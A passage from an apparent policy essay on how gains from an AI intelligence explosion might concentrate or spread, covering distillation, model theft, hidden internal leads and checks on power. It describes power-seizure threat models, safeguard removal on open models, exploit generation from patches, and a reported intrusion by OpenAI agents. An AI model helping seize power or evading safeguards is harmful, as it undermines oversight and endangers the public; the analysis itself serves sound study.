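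Training on a rival's outputs is more one-sided. A company asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion tokens have been enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another model.

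Distillation works less well when the new model is small. On a mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch expects that a developer would still need its own large-scale training by trial and error to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

Stealing a model, as in *AI 2027*, could close a gap much faster, because the thief doesn't have to work out the method or wait for a training run. The thief would match the leader on the day of the theft, but could fall behind again if it had fewer computers for the next round of research.

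With the other channels, the rival usually has to train a model after learning the method. If that took three months and the leader's capability were doubling every month, the leader would become eight times as capable in the meantime. The rival could shorten its training run, but so could the leader. So if training took much longer than discovery, an explosion might stay with one developer, at least for a while, even if its methods were published.

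### What a leader can keep

Companies have become more cautious about releasing their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing before releasing the model to the public. AISI said Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

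The restricted model, Mythos, seems to have had a large effect on software security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Many people benefited when flaws were repaired, although most of them couldn't use the model. A rival couldn't train on the model's answers unless it had access through a partner.

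OpenAI published its mathematics manuscripts without the model or the prompts. Other mathematicians could build on the proofs, but they could not use the model to produce more.

The leading companies also keep many of their research methods secret, which was one reason for the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. Methods for speeding up research may be easier to hide than a new kind of model, because customers never see them.

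Competitors can copy ideas more easily than they can acquire compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Most of that compute goes to experiments, so a company with more of it can test more ideas. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold gap but probably not all of it.

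A gap in compute could matter more as AI does more of the research. A company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI researchers, and they'll also be more capable if its best model is better. Epoch therefore thinks the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in compute doesn't.

But this mostly separates a few rich companies from everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have very large amounts of compute, so none has a tenfold advantage over the other two. On this evidence, an explosion shared by a few companies looks more likely than one confined to a single company, unless one of them makes a major discovery and keeps it secret.

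### Why rankings can't reveal an internal lead

A public ranking records when a company released a model or had it tested, which may be long after the company began using it. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because it would use the AI systems internally first.

Suppose two companies release models with the same score on the same day. Company A finished its model five months ago and has used it for research since. Company B finished its model last month. The ranking shows a tie, but A reached that level four months before B. If A's capability has doubled every month since it finished that model, its best internal model could now be 32 times as capable as the one it released, while B's might be only twice as capable as the one B released.

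Withholding models can make a developer's rivals appear to be catching up, because Epoch can give an index score only to models with enough public test results. If the leading developer stopped releasing models, another would soon take first place in the index, and open models would seem to be closing in on the frontier. Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased, with no score.

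Outsiders can also overestimate a developer's lead if they assume an unreleased model is far better than anything else, when the company may be holding it back because it is unsafe or too expensive to run. To judge the lead, they would need to know when each model finished training, when staff began using it and how well it did on private tests. METR had some of this information for Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell from one company's records whether it is ahead of the others. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from all the leading developers, which would make a comparison possible.

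### What happens to checks on power

If one developer kept its gains, it could become powerful long before it controlled much of the economy. Chan and colleagues describe how people with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to persuade important decision-makers. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over a government in much the same way. Anyone seizing power today needs the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, a safeguard that would weaken if AI did their work.

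A government could use an intelligence explosion that stayed with one developer to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyber operations. Rivals that saw this coming might threaten or attack while the countries were still fairly evenly matched.

Forethought's slower loops would leave more influence with other companies and countries, because progress would also require their chips and factories.

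Spreading the gains helps preserve checks on the leading developer because courts, regulators, competitors and other countries can then use AI nearly as good as its own. In one small example, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more.

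A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch has since found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Chan and colleagues see the same problem in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but somebody has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

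Wide access also makes it harder to restrict the use of AI or pause its development. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that people can easily bypass the safeguards on a downloaded model because nobody controls access to it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models yet. If the leading developer stops and a follower seven months behind keeps going, the pause delays the next level of capability by about seven months at most. A longer delay requires the followers to agree to pause too, and the more followers there are, the harder an agreement is to reach and verify.

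A few people could decide to slow a contained explosion, but few others could make them do so. A distributed explosion would leave many people able to resist an abuse of power, though no small group could stop the whole process.

The speed of the explosion affects this trade-off. If capability doubles once a year, a follower seven months behind has AI about two-thirds as capable as the leader's, which may be good enough to act as a check. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is 128 times as capable as the follower's, which may then provide very little protection. Yet if the follower stays seven months behind and publishes its models, any dangerous capability the leader has today will be available to everyone in seven months. A fast explosion could therefore concentrate power and spread dangerous capabilities at the same time.
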